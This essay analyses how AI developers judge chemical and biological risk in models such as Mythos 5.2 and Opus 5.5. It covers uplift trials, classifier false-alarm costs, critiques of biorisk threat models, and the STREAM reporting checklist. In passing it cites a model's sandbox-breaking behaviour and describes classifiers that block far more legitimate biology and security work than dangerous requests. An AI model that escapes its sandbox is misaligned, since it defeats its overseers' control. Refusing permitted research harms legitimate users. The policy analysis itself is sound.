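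*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Anthropic's account of November results from an exercise in which people had 16 hours to work on a scientific problem with access to its newest model, Mythos 5.2. One scenario involved viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the submissions without the model, compared with 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. However, no submission had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Mythos 5.2 still overestimated how new its ideas were and cited papers of little relevance.

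The time saved suggests that the model helps substantially, but the low feasibility scores and poor judgement suggest that it can't replace an expert. Anthropic gave more weight to the low scores and poor judgement. A knowledge test could hardly have distinguished substantial help from the ability to replace an expert, since a model can know the literature thoroughly and still misjudge which idea is worth pursuing.

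Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below CB-2 but wants to know what higher number would have changed the decision. The estimated time saved rose by almost 80% between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, but the classification stayed the same. He is not convinced that the method would detect the decisive improvement in advance.

A model's level doesn't fully determine its safeguards. Anthropic treats Claude Sonnet 5.5 as CB-1 and gives it the same chemical and biological protections as Claude Opus 5. Opus 5.5 is also CB-1, but Anthropic released it with the expanded biological safeguards it had developed for Claude Fable 5, the more restricted version of Mythos 5. In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz asks why Fable needs stricter biology classifiers than Opus 5 when Opus 5 looks slightly better at virology. Anthropic explained that Opus 5 wasted effort checking its own work and misjudged the scope of tasks.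 That may justify a difference in safeguards, but an outsider can't infer that difference from the label "CB-1".

### The costs of the two mistakes

If a developer leaves a dangerous model without safeguards, many people could die, and no later correction would undo that. Some people with relevant skills already use models in worrying ways. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development* reports that Anthropic blocked scientists whose use "could support biological weapons development". The scientists may not have intended to develop weapons, but trained users may gain more from a model than novices do.

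A safeguard may not be running even after a developer has announced it. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the filters were off for 11 months in exchanges with Anthropic's contractors. The 133 million chats are evidence of how much use a safeguard can miss, though not of whether anyone sought dangerous help.

If a developer restricts a harmless model, it slightly inconveniences many people. Dangerous requests are so rare that most of the requests blocked by even an accurate classifier are legitimate. Suppose 100 of 10 million biology requests are dangerous, and a classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It blocks 95 dangerous requests and about 100,000 legitimate ones, or more than 1,000 legitimate requests for every dangerous one.

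Anthropic's adjustments suggest that its first restrictions on Fable 5 were much too broad. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce false alarms. Virology and toxicology remained blocked, although people who study vaccines and poisons work in those fields. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% less biology than Fable 5.1, and that Anthropic considers the safeguards equally robust. If Fable 5.1 blocked biology as often as the adjusted Fable 5, about 9 of every 100 original blocks would remain in Fable 5.2 (100 × 0.15 × 0.6).

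Developers can make false alarms less disruptive. When Fable 5.2 blocks a biology request, Opus 5 answers instead. For Opus 5.5, Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) describes a programme that organisations can apply to if the safeguards impede their biological research. Applying may be easier for a university department than for a student or an independent researcher.

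OpenAI warned that Astra's cyber safeguards might slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work and long tasks with no obvious connection to security. A ChatGPT user may be able to review a paused action and continue, but a task that runs through OpenAI's API simply stops. This is a serious problem if the user is repairing a flaw that an attacker wants to exploit.

Reducing false alarms also lets a developer justify safeguards on weaker evidence of danger. In the earlier calculation, a missed danger was 100 times as bad as the burden of safeguards, so precaution made sense above a 1% chance of danger. If better classifiers removed 91% of that burden and protected just as well, that threshold would fall to 0.09%.

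Repeated precautions have another drawback, which is harder to measure. If a company labels a model High whenever it can't exclude the capability, the label may mean proven danger in one case and unresolved doubt in another. People may then take it less seriously when the evidence is strong. OpenAI avoided this with Astra by announcing first that it could not rule out Critical and later that the model had reached it. Developers could report the two kinds of finding separately and still apply the same safeguards.

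### The objection from thin threat models

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, by Aidan Peppin and colleagues, questions the threat models behind concern about biological risk. A threat model is an account of who might cause harm and how. The paper argues that existing threat models of how AI increases biological risk are often speculative, and that the methods for testing them are immature.

Peppin and colleagues reviewed four early studies of people who used language models to plan biological attacks. One did not compare the models with the internet alone. RAND's study and OpenAI's found no statistically significant uplift. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 without specifying how many people took part. Gryphon Scientific took part in three of the four, so the studies were not fully independent.

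Peppin and colleagues found no study of how a gain in information affects the later stages of an attack, so even a clear gain would not have settled the question of risk for them. They cited estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and materials. They were also sceptical about specialised biological AI tools, because predictions that look good on a computer often fail in real conditions. They concluded that the models then available posed no immediate risk, and recommended studying every stage of an attack, concentrating on models built for biology, and basing policy on more precise threat models.

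Part of this is out of date, since later trials found large gains when novices used newer models for written biology tasks. But no study has yet tracked whether people with better information go on to complete a whole pathway, so it is still reasonable to object that developers infer too much from what a model knows.

Ho and Berg accept much of the criticism but still consider Anthropic's precaution with Opus 4 largely justified. Written tests leave out physical work, but they cover a fair part of the process of making a weapon, and the models did well on that part. Getting the missing evidence would require expensive physical trials. Developers can't run these for every model, and the results might not settle the question either. If safeguards had to wait until the most sceptical experts were satisfied, developers might release several more generations of models first.

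Ho and Berg also suggest that companies may test or report too little because they want to avoid extra restrictions, so strong evidence may be lacking partly because strong tests have not been run. The early studies were inconclusive, so they could not justify ruling out the danger either.

The argument for precaution is strongest when the safeguards are narrow and reversible. Peppin and colleagues have a better case against laws that require particular tests before anyone has shown what those tests measure. They also raise the question of when a precaution should end, which Ho and Berg's argument leaves open. Models keep learning more biology, so a company that can't rule out danger today will probably find that harder to do next year. The company would need a more detailed threat model to know which results would justify relaxing the safeguards.

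### Checking the step from score to decision

Outsiders can't check these judgements unless developers explain how they got from the results to the decision. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a reporting standard developed in consultation with 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. It covers chemistry and biology question sets graded automatically or by experts, though McCaslin and colleagues think developers could extend it to cyber and AI research.

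Under STREAM, a developer should state:

- which threat a test relates to, and which results would rule the capability in or out;
- how many questions the test has, how people or software graded them, and an example of a question and answer;
- which version of the model it tested, with which safeguards active, and how it tried to get the best performance;
- the model's typical and best scores, how uncertain they are, and how they change under other conditions;
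- how human experts performed and how the developer recruited them, or why no human comparison was possible;
- what it concluded, what would have shown the conclusion to be wrong, and whether anyone disagreed.

The last group of requirements matters most for the decision. It includes what the developer expects from its models in the near future and how long staff had to interpret the results before release. An outsider who knows that staff had only two days can treat a confident conclusion with more caution.

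Some of these details could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave them out of the public report, show them to an independent body such as an AI security institute, and publish a statement from that body. They also stress that STREAM measures the quality of reporting, so a developer could meet every requirement with a test that has little to do with real danger.

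As an example of how to use the checklist, the table compares the passage on chemical and biological risk in the executive summary of the Opus 5.5 system card with the relevant STREAM requirements. A summary should let a reader follow the decision, but grading methods and the number of questions belong in the sections on individual tests.

| STREAM requirement | What the passage states | What a reader still needs |
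|---|---|---|
| The threat | Making non-novel weapons (CB-1) and novel ones (CB-2) | Which users Anthropic had in mind |
| Results that rule the capability in or out | Several weaknesses kept the model below CB-2 | Which weaknesses, and how many would have to disappear |
| A comparison | The model differed "only modestly" from Mythos 5.1 | The size of the difference, and how experts perform |
| A conclusion tied to evidence | The weaknesses limit the model's ability to replace scarce experts | The results that show this |
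| What would prove the conclusion wrong | Nothing | A result that would have led to CB-2 |
| Expected future performance | Nothing | Whether Anthropic expects the next model to reach CB-2 |
| Time to interpret results, and disagreements | Nothing | How long staff had, and whether any of them objected |

The passage handles the basic reasoning well by naming the level, giving a reason and connecting that reason to the threshold's wording. But much of its argument depends on the comparison with Mythos 5.1, and therefore on an earlier decision. If Anthropic was wrong about Mythos 5.1, it is probably wrong about Opus 5.5 too, so a reader has to check both system cards.

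When a summary mentions outside testing, readers also need to check what the testers set out to do. According to the summary, external testing for AI research produced findings consistent with Anthropic's conclusion. METR (2026), one of the external testers, had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days and used five tasks to help judge whether the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research. But METR specified that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, so its findings can support the company's conclusion without confirming that Anthropic applied its own threshold correctly.

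The most useful addition to the chemical and biological passage would be a condition that Anthropic had set before testing. For example, Anthropic could commit to treating a model as CB-2, or to commissioning an outside review, if independent graders rated several submissions above 6 out of 10 for feasibility. Experts could then argue about whether 6 was the right number and, when the next model came out, check whether Anthropic had kept its commitment.
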